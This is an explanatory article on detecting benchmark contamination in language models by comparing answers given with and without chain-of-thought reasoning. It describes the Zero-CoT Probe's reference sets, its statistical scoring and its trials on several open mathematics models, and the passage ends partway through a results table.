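# Output-only contamination tests for language models: comparing answers with and without chain-of-thought reasoning

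## What a zero-step answer is and what a correct one can mean

An output-only contamination test checks whether a language model learned the answers to a published test during training, using only the text the model returns. The tester asks the model each question twice, once letting it write out its reasoning and once requiring an immediate answer. Usually the tester also tries new versions of the questions with the numbers changed. A model that immediately answers the original questions correctly but fails on the new versions has probably memorized the answers.

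### Benchmarks and contamination

The published tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. Developers run them on each new model to compare its score with other models' scores. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) calls them "standardized tests" for artificial intelligence. A benchmark item is one question and its answer. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a stack of six books is 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch. The question is how many pages each book has on average, and the answer is 160.

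Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers, verbatim or reworded, in a model's training data. It is usually unintentional. Developers train models on huge collections of text from the public web, which also contains benchmarks. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) points out that benchmark answers also appear in academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. Anthropic was concerned about a model that came across the answers while searching the web during a test, but developers can also collect the same pages as training text.

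Training data sometimes contains exact copies of test questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 and found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word. (Olmo 3's developers have since corrected this.) There are signs that commercial models have also been trained on test material. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs taken from public code. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some of the tasks.

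Rephrased test questions can also end up in training data. The German consortium behind the open model Soofi S meant to train it on rephrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks, which it selected by label. But GPQA, a science benchmark, labels its test questions "train", so the training data included rephrased and machine-translated versions of them. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model*, the model's score on the affected tasks rose from 32.3 to 43.4 points during training, which looked no different from its progress on other tests. Outsiders were able to find the mistake only because the consortium had published the data.

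A third route is synthetic data, text that one model writes and another trains on. Such text can closely resemble benchmark questions even if nobody copied them. Lan and colleagues also consider publishers who deliberately paraphrase a benchmark to climb a leaderboard, and they call all contamination by altered copies "evasive", whether or not it is deliberate. Deleting exact copies does not remove this contamination. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions and records of online discussions among the things that can remain.

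Contamination matters because a benchmark score is supposed to indicate how well a model will do on questions it has not seen. OpenAI compares contamination to giving students the problems and solutions before the exam. To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on exact copies of half the items in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on those items and by 9 on the other half, so part of the gain on the trained items came from practice at that kind of task and part from training on the items themselves. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which masked or noisy versions of test examples helped almost as much as clean ones.

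A model has memorised a question if it has stored the link between that question and its answer, so that it can give the answer without working it out. Contamination does not guarantee memorisation, because a model may train on a question and retain nothing usable. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) cites evidence that model size, learning rate and the question's position in the training data all affect whether the model benefits.

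### What an auditor can see

Cheng and colleagues sort detection methods by how much access they require. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before producing each token, it assigns a probability to every candidate. Many providers do not disclose these probabilities.

| Access | Usual name | What an auditor can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | White-box | Search it for the benchmark's questions | Developers rarely disclose it |
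| Token probabilities | Gray-box | Check whether the model gives the benchmark's text or answers unusually high probability | Many commercial models withhold them |
| Returned text | Black-box | Mark the answers, or compare them with one another | Recall and reasoning can produce the same text |

"Output-only" refers to the bottom row. An output-only score measures either accuracy, the share of answers that are right, or consistency, the share of questions on which the model's immediate answer matches the one it gives after reasoning, whether right or wrong. "Black-box" is a less reliable term because authors use it differently. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues test whether a model gives the published order of a benchmark's questions a much higher probability than shuffled orders. Their test belongs in the middle row because it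 needs those probabilities, though it doesn't need the training data or the model's internal parameters.

Searching the training data would be the most direct check, but the data is often secret, and searching works badly on altered copies of test items. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for "semantic duplicates", examples that differ in wording from a test item but teach a model enough to solve it. They found at least one for every MBPP item and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a benchmark of competitive programming. They then tested the filters that developers use to clean training data, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

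An auditor without access to the training data can try to make the model reproduce it. Lan and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Math, whose developers confirm that they trained it on questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. They gave the model the first 40% of each question and sampled 16 continuations. At least one continuation reached the right answer for 38.6% of the questions in their original wording, compared with 19.1% when the questions were reworded. Rewording reduced the score on a test based on token probabilities even more, from 0.730 to 0.191. Even the higher score was below 0.85, the test's threshold for calling a benchmark contaminated.

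Text-only tests of whether a passage was in the training data have a poor record more generally. In *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026) tried several on six models, using passages from scientific papers and Wikipedia, and none did much better than chance. They had to infer from dates which passages the models had trained on, so some of their labels may be wrong. They also point out that as models get better at reasoning, it becomes harder to tell whether a model remembered a missing piece of text or inferred it, a problem that better labels would not fix. OpenAI's audit shows that successful recitation can be very strong evidence of contamination, but a model that fails to recite an answer may still have it stored.

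### Answering with and without written steps

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. For the books, it might be "12 times 80 is 960 pages; 960 divided by 6 is 160." The answer at the end is the full-reasoning answer. If the model has to reply "160" without writing anything first, that is a zero-step answer, also called zero-CoT or no-CoT in the literature.

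The written steps are part of the computation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Once the model has written "960", that number becomes part of the input for the next token, so the model does not have to carry it internally. Gan and colleagues review proofs that a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only a restricted class of problems (known as TC⁰) if it writes no steps. This restriction concerns how the work grows as problems get larger, so it does not rule out one multiplication and one division.

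If a tester can run the model directly, the simplest way to suppress the steps is to write the beginning of the model's reply. Lan and colleagues write "The final answer is" and open an answer box, so that the model can only continue with the answer. Many commercial services do not let users start the reply, so the tester instead tells the model to put its final answer in a box and write nothing else. This method is weaker because the model may not comply.

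Zero-step answers are useful because reasoning can hide memorisation. Lan and colleagues let Qwen2.5-Math reason in full on GSM8K, school word problems that its developers had also used in training. It got 95.8% right, and 96.2% on new questions of the same kind with different numbers and wording. A model that can work out nearly every question scores about the same whether or not it also remembers some of the answers.

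### Four ways to be right

Suppose a model answers "160" to the question about the books, with no steps. It may have recalled the answer because it learned to associate that number with that question during training. This association can survive rewording. Lan and colleagues change the books to a pile of tomes belonging to someone called Maria, and the answer is still 160.

Alternatively, the model may have multiplied and divided inside its layers without writing anything down. This is called latent computation, and Lan and colleagues informally call the ability a "superpower". Gan and colleagues review a proof that a transformer can compress some long step-by-step processes into far fewer layers than the processes have steps. The proof shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it, so experiments have to measure how much latent computation a particular model does.

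The question may also reveal the answer. If the options for the books were 2, 160, 9,000 and 70,000 pages, a model could choose 160 because it is the only ordinary length for a book. This shortcut requires neither memory of the item nor arithmetic.

Finally, a correct answer can be luck. Blind guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. Spiesberger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, a set of mystery stories on which guessing would give about 24%. We can learn very little about the model from a score that close to chance. Lucky guesses are less likely when the answer is a number, but they still happen because many answers are small whole numbers.

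Lan and colleagues consider only memorisation and latent computation as explanations for a correct answer given without written steps. This simplification is fair when the model must produce a number itself, but not when it chooses from a list.

An invented example shows why accuracy cannot distinguish between the explanations. Three models give zero-step answers to a test of 100 questions with four options each. Each model has some way of getting 20 questions right and guesses at the other 80, getting a quarter of those right, so all three score 40%.

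| Zero-step answers to 100 questions | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right by recall | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Right by latent computation | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Right by a shortcut | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Right by luck | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Zero-step accuracy** | **40%** | **40%** | **40%** |

Only Model A has memorised anything, and its score is the same as the others'.

### The reasoning gap and the reference gap

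Testers therefore look at the reasoning gap, which is full-reasoning accuracy minus zero-step accuracy on the same questions. Contamination should shrink this gap, because a model that has stored an answer loses less when it cannot write out the steps. Suppose Model A scores 90% with full reasoning. Before contamination, its zero-step answers to all 100 questions would have been guesses, with about 25 right, a gap of 65 points. After contamination, it gets 40 right without reasoning, so the gap is 50 points.

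But if Model B also reaches 90% with full reasoning, its gap is 50 points too, and it is clean. A small reasoning gap may just mean that the model is good at mental arithmetic or that the questions are easy. Contamination also doesn't always shrink the gap. If contamination had also raised Model A's full-reasoning accuracy from 75% to 90%, the gap would have been 50 points before and after.

The reference gap is zero-step accuracy on the original questions minus zero-step accuracy on a reference set, which contains new questions made by changing the numbers and wording of the originals but keeping the method of solution. In Lan and colleagues' reference version of the books question, Emily has five notebooks in a stack 15 inches high, with 90 pages to the inch, and the answer is 270. Recalling a stored "160" doesn't help here, but a model that multiplies and divides should do about as well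 as on the original. Contamination should therefore raise the reference gap.

Model A has no answers to recall for the new questions, so it guesses and gets about 25 right, which gives a reference gap of 15 points. Model B stays at about 40, so its gap is close to zero. Model C also stays at 40 if the new options preserve the shortcut. If the rewriting happens to remove the shortcut, Model C drops to 25 and shows the same gap as Model A, even though it has memorised nothing. The same false alarm can arise if the new numbers make the sums harder to do without writing out the steps.

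Chance also makes the comparison less reliable. With 100 questions, guessing alone typically moves each score by about four points in either direction, so Model B could easily show a reference gap of five points without any contamination. The Zero-CoT Probe, the test that Lan and colleagues built on the reference gap, therefore also accounts for how likely a gap of that size would be by chance.

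## The Zero-CoT Probe: how the test works

Lan and colleagues published the Zero-CoT Probe in May 2026 and revised it that October. To use it, an auditor measures the reference gap, calculates how often chance would produce a gap that large, and converts the result into a number from 0.5 to 1 called Contamination Confidence.

### Forcing an immediate answer

The auditor first has to stop the model from writing out its reasoning, either by writing the start of the reply for an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) or by instructing a commercial model to answer directly. Lan and colleagues warn that such instructions may work less well on future models. Some models reason in a separate stage before the visible reply. The auditor has to switch that stage off, as Lan and colleagues did with the open model Qwen3-8B, or an answer that looks immediate may come after pages of reasoning.

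A model that normally writes out its steps may do badly without them for reasons unrelated to memory, such as an unfamiliar reply format. The probe accounts for this by testing both sets of questions the same way, so an unfamiliar format should lower both scores by a similar amount and leave the reference gap roughly unchanged.

The auditor also has the model answer the questions with full reasoning. The auditor uses those answers to calculate one of the four scores and to help check whether the two sets are equally hard.

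### Building the reference set

Lan and colleagues start from benchmark items that have a question, a worked solution and an answer. They give each item to a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which rewrites all three parts. The books question from the previous section changes like this:

| | Original | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 6 books | 5 notebooks |
| Height of the stack | 12 inches | 15 inches |
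| Pages per inch | 80 | 90 |
| Working | 12 × 80 ÷ 6 | 15 × 90 ÷ 5 |
| Answer | 160 | 270 |

The instructions require o3-mini to keep each new number close in size to the original. If the original has a 50, the new number should be between 30 and 80, not 5 or 500. Whole numbers must stay whole, the new answer should be about as large as the old one, and the method of solution must stay the same. These rules reduce the risk of a false alarm caused by new sums that are harder to do without written steps.

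Two other models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then check the new item independently. If either rejects it, o3-mini tries again. The checkers see only the new question, solution and answer, and judge whether the mathematics is correct. Without the original, they cannot tell whether the new question is harder or needs a different method, so the test relies on o3-mini to follow its instructions on those points.

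Rewritten questions vary in how closely they follow the originals. In another of Lan and colleagues' examples, the original asks for the value of (*a*³ + 4*b*⁴)/8 when *a* = 4 and *b* = 2, which is 16. The reference question asks for (*x*⁴ + 2*y*²)/6 when *x* = 2 and *y* = 5, which is 11. Both calculations involve powers, a sum and a division, but the exponents differ as well as the numbers, so they are less alike than the calculations for the books and the notebooks.

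Three PhD students and two undergraduates checked a sample of the results. Each rated 20 items from GSM8K and 20 from MATH, for a total of 100 items per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Correct | Equally hard | Reference harder | Original harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99 | 93 | 5 | 2 |
| MATH | 99 | 94 | 4 | 2 |

The error rate is low enough to ignore. If one reference answer in 100 is wrong, the model loses at most one percentage point on the reference set. The difficulty ratings are less reliable. Only one person rated each item, so agreement between raters can't be measured, and how hard a question seems to a person may be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model to answer without written steps.

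Lan and colleagues do not publish their reference set. A developer who had it could train a model on it, which would raise the model's zero-step accuracy on the reference questions and close the gap. Developers can still write their own variations on a benchmark, but with so many possible combinations of numbers, they are very unlikely to produce the same ones. If a model trains on enough variations to answer unseen ones equally well, Lan and colleagues say it has learned the kind of problem and consider a low Contamination Confidence correct. The probe therefore tests for memorised answers, which is narrower than testing for contamination.

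### Four ways to score the answers

Lan and colleagues use two output-only scores, accuracy and consistency, and two token-probability scores, P_first and P_all.

| Score | What the auditor records for each question | Needs the answer key | Needs token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the zero-step answer is right | Yes | No |
| Consistency | Whether the zero-step answer matches the full-reasoning answer | No | No |
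| P_first | The probability the model gives to the first token of the correct answer | Yes | Yes |
| P_all | The probabilities the model gives to all the tokens of the correct answer | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a model splits "160" into the tokens "1", "6" and "0". P_first uses only the probability of the "1", while P_all uses the probabilities of all three tokens. Both can reveal partial memorization that accuracy would miss. For example, contamination might raise the probability of the right answer from 5% to 30% while another answer remains more likely. A model that always writes its most likely answer would get the question wrong with or without contamination, so its accuracy would not change.

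With this extra detail, an auditor needs fewer questions. From an experiment with one contaminated model, Lan and colleagues conclude that 50 to 100 questions are enough for the token-probability scores, and they suggest 200 to 500 for accuracy and about 1,000 for consistency.

Consistency needs no answer key because it compares the model's answers with each other. If the model puts 160 in the box and later reasons its way to 160, the answers match, whether or not 160 is correct. It is the only one of the four scores an auditor can use when a benchmark's owners keep the answers secret. The auditor would have to build the reference set differently, though, because o3-mini works from the original solution and answer.

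On easy benchmarks consistency is almost the same thing as accuracy. Take the questions that the model gets right with full reasoning. On those, the zero-step answer matches the full-reasoning answer exactly when the zero-step answer is right too, so both scores count the same questions. They can differ only on questions that the model gets wrong with full reasoning. If *F* is full-reasoning accuracy, those questions are a share 1 − *F* of the total, so

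|consistency − accuracy| ≤ 1 − *F*

Qwen2.5-Math gets 95.8% of the GSM8K questions right with full reasoning, so its accuracy without reasoning and its consistency (how often its answers with and without reasoning match) can differ by at most 4.2 points. Both were 45.8%. If both scores point to contamination on such a benchmark, an auditor has one finding, not two.

The two scores differ on harder benchmarks. Lan and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen2.5-Math on reworded questions from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. On the reference set for those questions, its zero-step accuracy was 17.5% and its consistency was 23.2%. The difference means the model gave the same wrong answer with and without reasoning on at least 5.7% of the questions. These shared mistakes count as matches in the consistency score, although they are no evidence that the model has stored a correct answer.

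### How the two gaps are related

The probe tests the reference gap. To see how this relates to the reasoning gap, write *F* and *Z* for full-reasoning and zero-step accuracy on the original questions, and *F*′ and *Z*′ for the same scores on the reference set. The reasoning gap is *F* − *Z* on the originals and *F*′ − *Z*′ on the reference set. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

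(*F*′ − *Z*′) − (*F* − *Z*) = (*Z* − *Z*′) + (*F*′ − *F*)

The reference gap is *Z* − *Z*′. If full-reasoning accuracy is the same on both sets (*F*′ = *F*), this gap equals the difference between the two reasoning gaps. In that case, it measures how many more points the model gains from writing out its steps on new questions than on the originals.

Qwen2.5-Math's results on GSM8K come close to this case:

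| | Original | Reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-reasoning accuracy | 95.8% | 96.2% | 0.4 |
| Zero-step accuracy | 45.8% | 33.4% | 12.4 |
| Reasoning gap | 50.0 | 62.8 | 12.8 |

The reference gap is 12.4 points and the reasoning gaps differ by 12.8. The remaining 0.4 comes from the small difference in full-reasoning accuracy.

The reference gap can be misleading if full-reasoning accuracy differs between the two sets. Suppose a clean model scores 90% with full reasoning and 40% without it on the original questions, and 80% and 30% on the reference questions. The reference gap is 10 points, but the reasoning gap is 50 points on both sets, so a simpler explanation than contamination is that the reference questions are harder. Lan and colleagues therefore check that full-reasoning accuracy is about the same on both sets, although two scores near 96% could hide a difference in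 difficulty.

### Testing the difference

Each reference question comes from one original question, so the auditor can compare the results in pairs. Lan and colleagues compare accuracy and consistency using McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results with two possible values, such as right or wrong.

One of their smaller samples shows how it works. They gave the model they had trained on Omni-MATH 50 of the contaminated questions and the 50 matching reference questions. It got 28% of the originals right (14 questions) and 18% of the reference questions (9). They don't print the paired results, but working back from the Contamination Confidence they report, 0.578, gives these counts:

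| | Reference right | Reference wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| **Original wrong** | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| **Total** | 9 | 41 | 50 |

McNemar's test excludes the 5 pairs in which the model got both questions right and the 32 in which it got both wrong, since they do not favour either set. Of the remaining 13 pairs, the model got only the original question right in 9 and only the reference question right in 4.

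If the model had no real advantage on the originals, each of those 13 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Of the 2¹³ = 8,192 possible sequences of 13 tosses, 1,093 have nine or more heads. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable to the originals when there is no real advantage, is therefore 1,093 ÷ 8,192 = 0.133. The test is one-sided, counting only results that favour the originals, because contamination should help the model on the originals and not on the reference set.

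Statisticians call this version of the test exact, and it is rather cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions in 9,595 scenarios with between 10 and 100 pairs and no real difference. A test at the 5% level may raise a false alarm in up to 5% of such cases. The exact version did so in 2% on average, but its caution also makes it miss more real differences. Fagerland and colleagues recommend a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. For the 50 questions above, that would lower the p-value from 0.133 to 0.090 and raise Contamination Confidence from 0.58 to 0.63.

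McNemar's test does not work for P_first and P_all, which are not simply right or wrong, so Lan and colleagues use a bootstrap. They draw 10,000 random samples from the results, with replacement, and estimate the p-value from them. The smallest nonzero p-value this can produce is 1 in 10,000, which corresponds to a Contamination Confidence of 0.998. When no sample counts against contamination, they report the score as "> 0.998".

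### From a p-value to Contamination Confidence

A p-value of 0.05 does not mean that contamination is 95% likely. It means that a gap at least this large would appear in 5% of audits if the model had no real advantage on the originals. To get from there to a probability of contamination, we need Bayes' theorem:

odds of contamination after the test = Bayes factor × odds of contamination before the test

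The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the result is if the model is contaminated than if it is clean. The likelihood for a clean model is easy to work out, because a valid test of a clean model is equally likely to give any p-value between 0 and 1. If the model is contaminated, how small the p-values tend to be depends on how many answers it has stored and how reliably it recalls them. The auditor knows neither, so that likelihood is hard to work out.

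Lan and colleagues avoid this problem with a formula from Sellke, Bayarri and Berger's *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (2001). The formula gives the largest Bayes factor that a p-value can reasonably support, so the auditor does not need to know the true Bayes factor.

The derivation starts from the idea that a contaminated model should produce small p-values more often than large ones. Sellke and colleagues represent this with a family of curves that show how likely each p-value is:

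*f*(*p*) = *ξp*^(*ξ*−1), where 0 < *ξ* ≤ 1

When *ξ* is 1 the curve is flat at a height of 1, which is also the curve for a clean model. Smaller values of *ξ* put more of the probability near zero. For the p-value that the auditor actually observed, we now choose whichever *ξ* makes the curve highest at that point. Calculus gives *ξ* = −1/ln *p*. With that choice *p*^*ξ* equals 1/*e*, and the height of the curve is 1/(−*e* · *p* · ln *p*). Dividing the clean model's height of 1 by this gives

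*b* = −*e* · *p* · ln *p*

So *b* is the lowest ratio of "clean" to "contaminated" for any curve in the family, and 1/*b* is the highest Bayes factor in favour of contamination. This holds for p-values below 1/*e* (about 0.368). Above that, the best *ξ* would be greater than 1, which is outside the family's range, so the flat curve is the best available and *b* is 1.

Finally, Lan and colleagues assume that contamination was as likely as not before the test. The odds after the test are then at most 1/*b* to 1. Turning those odds into a probability gives the score:

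*C* = 1/(1 + *b*) if *p* < 1/*e*, and *C* = 0.5 otherwise

For *p* = 0.05, ln *p* is −2.996, so *b* is 2.718 × 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.407 and *C* is 1/1.407 = 0.71. The same calculation gives the other values in this table. The last column shows the result if the auditor thought beforehand that contamination was only 10% likely.

| p-value | *b* | Contamination Confidence | With a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
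| 0.368 or more | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.626 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.407 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

### What the score means

In their appendix, Lan and colleagues describe Contamination Confidence as an upper bound on the probability of contamination given the data. If the odds were even before the test, a score of 0.71 means the probability of contamination is at most 71%. This description is more accurate than the one in their main text, where they say the score represents the probability itself.

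The real figure can be much lower. Sellke and colleagues describe a simulation of many drug trials in which half the drugs have a negligible effect. Among the trials with a p-value close to 0.05, at least 23% of the drugs have a negligible effect. Typically the share is close to 50%, so the p-value gives the researchers almost no information. Their formula was meant to show that p-values are weaker evidence than people think, even on the most generous reading. They say it is biased against the null hypothesis, which in an audit is the hypothesis that the model is clean.

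Sellke and colleagues prove the bound for a much wider class of curves than the family above, but not for every curve. In their drug example, alternatives chosen to best fit a p-value of 0.05 give odds of 3.7 to 1, compared with 2.5 to 1 from the formula.

A more awkward problem is that they developed the formula mainly for "precise" null hypotheses, such as the hypothesis that a drug has no effect at all. Lan and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the model does no better on the originals than on the reference set, which includes the possibility that it does much worse. For one-sided hypotheses like this, Berger (2003) notes that p-values and Bayesian probabilities are often similar. On that view, a p-value of 0.05 could mean about a 95% probability that the model has a real advantage on the originals, well above the supposed limit of 71%. The 71% limit is still reasonable if the reference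 questions are well matched to the originals, because a clean model's true gap should then be very close to zero, which makes the precise hypothesis the sensible one to test.

The assumption of even odds can matter more than any of this. Suppose an audit gives a p-value of 0.01, which gives a score of 0.89 at even odds. If contamination was 10% likely beforehand, the odds were 1 to 9. The Bayes factor is at most 1/0.125, or about 8, so the odds after the test are at most 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. A prior of 10% or less would make sense for a benchmark that came out after the developer collected the training data. For an old and popular benchmark that many websites have copied, even odds may be too low.

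The score also cannot fall below 0.5, so it can never show that a benchmark is clean. It is based on the best-fitting curve from the family for contaminated models, and that family includes the flat curve for clean models, so no p-value can be evidence against contamination. A model that does 20 points worse on the originals than on the reference set scores 0.5, and so does any model tested on only one pair of questions. An audit of 1,000 questions that finds no gap is decent evidence that the model has not memorised the answers, but it gets the same score as an audit too small to find anything.

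Lan and colleagues present the score as a measure of how severe contamination is, as well as how likely. It does not work well for that, because it depends heavily on the number of questions. In the experiment with Omni-MATH, the reference gap was about 10 points at three of the sample sizes:

| Questions | Original | Reference | Contamination Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28.0% | 18.0% | 0.578 |
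| 100 | 28.0% | 18.0% | 0.794 |
| 1,000 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 1.000 |

The model and its contamination were the same each time, and only the amount of evidence changed. With a large enough sample, even a gap of one or two points could bring the score close to 1, whether the gap came from a few memorised answers or from a reference set that was slightly too hard. The reference gap is a better guide to severity, and an auditor should report it next to the score.

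Lan and colleagues deliberately set no threshold above which a benchmark counts as contaminated. Anyone who chooses one can calculate its false-alarm rate from the p-value. If the two sets are equally hard, a clean model will reach 0.71 in at most one audit in 20, and 0.89 in at most one in 100. These rates apply to a single score on a single benchmark. An auditor who tries several scores on many models and benchmarks and reports only the highest will find some high ones even if every model is clean.

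## Trials on models whose training data is known

The Zero-CoT Probe is only useful if contaminated models get high scores and clean models don't. Checking this requires models whose training data is at least partly known. Lan and colleagues used existing models whose developers have said which benchmark questions they trained on, and contaminated two more models themselves.

### Questions the developers trained on

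GSM8K and MATH each have a test split, which developers use to measure their models, and a training split, which they can openly train on. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists both training splits among the sources for fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which the model was trained to solve problems. This stage used 580,000 English problems and about two million worked solutions, or three to four per problem. The model went through all of them three times, so it was trained on each problem about ten times on average.

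In these examples the answer came after written steps, so a model trained on them learns to produce the steps from the question and the answer from the steps. It wasn't obvious in advance that the model would also learn to produce the answer directly from the question, which is what the probe tests.

Lan and colleagues tested the version of Qwen2.5-Math with seven billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) and DeepSeek-Math, another open mathematics model of the same size. DeepSeek-Math's developers also report training on both splits. Lan and colleagues drew 500 questions from GSM8K's training split and 700 from MATH's, with 100 from each of MATH's seven problem types. The table gives the zero-step accuracy reported in the May version of their paper for the original questions, reworded copies with the same numbers, and the reference set.

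| | Original | Reworded | Reference | Confidence, original | Confidence, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 29.8% | 27.6% | 22.2% | 0.989 | 0.951 |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.1% | 30.0% | 20.7% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM8K | 45.8% | 42.0% | 33.4% | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 53.1% | 47.1% | 35.3% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The reference gap ranges from 7.6 points for DeepSeek-Math on GSM8K to about 18 for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH. The October revision slightly changed some figures, including DeepSeek-Math's scores on MATH, which became 37.3% and 20.4%. Results from the other three scoring methods agree with those based on accuracy. In the May version, the lowest Contamination Confidence across all scoring methods, models, benchmarks and wordings was 0.920.

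For Qwen2.5-Math on GSM8K, the probability of the answer's first token gave a slightly weaker result (0.962) than accuracy, even though token probabilities contain more detail. This may be because many answers begin with the same digit. A model that has stored "160" assigns a high probability to "1", but a clean model that can only roughly estimate the answer's size does too.

The revision also adds runs on MATH with Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, open models whose training data anyone can search. Without chain-of-thought reasoning, Olmo 2 answered 14.3% of the original questions and 10.0% of the reference questions correctly. Its Contamination Confidence was only 0.879, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, so a clean model would show a gap this large in about one of every 90 audits. An auditor who didn't know about the training data would have good reason to suspect contamination, but not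 enough evidence to conclude it.

Olmo 2's result looks less weak when measured as a share of its correct answers. It lost 30% of them when the questions changed, compared with 34% for Qwen2.5-Math on the same benchmark. Its drop in percentage points is much smaller than Qwen2.5-Math's because it answers few of the questions correctly without reasoning steps. A weaker model can therefore get a lower contamination score than a stronger one even if a similar share of its correct answers comes from memory.

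### Rewording the test instead of the training data

The reworded questions stand in for contamination by altered copies. A publisher who wants to hide contamination trains a model on paraphrased questions, then tests it on the originals. To avoid having to train models, Lan and colleagues reversed this by using paraphrased questions to test models that had already been trained on the originals. Either way, the wording differs between training and test, while the numbers and the answer stay the same. The model can therefore recall the answer only if it has linked it to the question's meaning and not just to the exact words.

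OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, with instructions to use new people, objects and sentence structure but copy every formula character for character. Rewording removed about a third of the reference gap in three of the four cases and 43% in the fourth, DeepSeek-Math on MATH, so most of the memorised answers survived the rewording. The recitation test described earlier succeeded about half as often on reworded questions.

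The reversal is only approximate. These models were trained on the original questions many times, and a model trained on a single paraphrase from a web page may form a much weaker link between question and answer. The experiment shows that a model can still recall a well-learned answer when the question is reworded, but not how often a model would learn the answer from a paraphrase. Lan and colleagues' own contaminated models, discussed below, provide a more direct test.

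### GSM1K as a clean control

A test that flags every model would also have passed these trials, so Lan and colleagues needed questions that the same two models had not trained on. They used GSM1K, a set of 1,205 word problems that imitates GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned it for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* to find out how much of the models' success on GSM8K came from contamination. People wrote all the questions without help from language models.

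Lan and colleagues say that GSM1K came out after both models had finished training. That is right for DeepSeek-Math, which dates from early 2024, but Zhang and colleagues described GSM1K in May 2024, four months before the report on Qwen2.5-Math. The control still works for Qwen2.5-Math because Zhang and colleagues published only about 50 of the questions at the time and promised to release the rest by June 2025.

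Lan and colleagues made a reference set for GSM1K in the same way as for GSM8K. If rewriting word problems made them harder to answer without steps, the scores should fall here too. In the October revision, they did not fall by much:

| Zero-step accuracy on GSM1K | Original | Reference | Reference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | 16.0% | 18.3% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 23.3% | 22.2% | 1.1 |

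In the May version, all eight Contamination Confidence scores for GSM1K were 0.56 or lower. That version gave DeepSeek-Math 21.5% on the reference set instead of 18.3%, so a figure like this can easily move by a few points. Lan and colleagues describe a sample of 500 questions. With a sample that size, chance typically shifts the reference gap by about two points in either direction. The control therefore makes it very unlikely that rewriting alone caused a gap of 12 points, but it can't rule out an effect of two or three points.

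Without reasoning steps, Qwen2.5-Math got 33.4% of the GSM8K reference questions right but only 23.3% of the GSM1K questions. This gap is harder to explain, because the model had not trained on either set and Zhang and colleagues designed GSM1K to be as hard as GSM8K, matching the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1K problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so GSM1K may even be slightly easier for humans. DeepSeek-Math shows the same pattern, with 22.2% on the GSM8K reference set and 16.0% on GSM1K.

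Part of the explanation may be that training on GSM8K also helps with questions modelled on it. Yang and colleagues say that the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-Math included synthetic problems derived from the two training splits, and some of these may have been close to the reference questions. If so, the reference score is higher than a clean model's would be, and the reference gap understates how much the model gained from its training. Alternatively, GSM1K may be harder than GSM8K to solve without written steps, for reasons its designers did not measure, which would make it a less exact match for this comparison.

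### Letting the model reason

The probe is based on the claim that reasoning hides memorisation. Lan and colleagues tested this by repeating the GSM8K comparison with full reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math then did about equally well on the original and reference questions. Contamination Confidence for accuracy dropped from 1.000 to 0.5, although the model and its training data were the same. Token probabilities were little better, with a highest score of 0.645.

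This table adds the reworded questions to the reasoning gaps given in the previous section:

| Qwen2.5-Math on GSM8K | Original | Reworded | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-reasoning accuracy | 95.8% | 94.6% | 96.2% |
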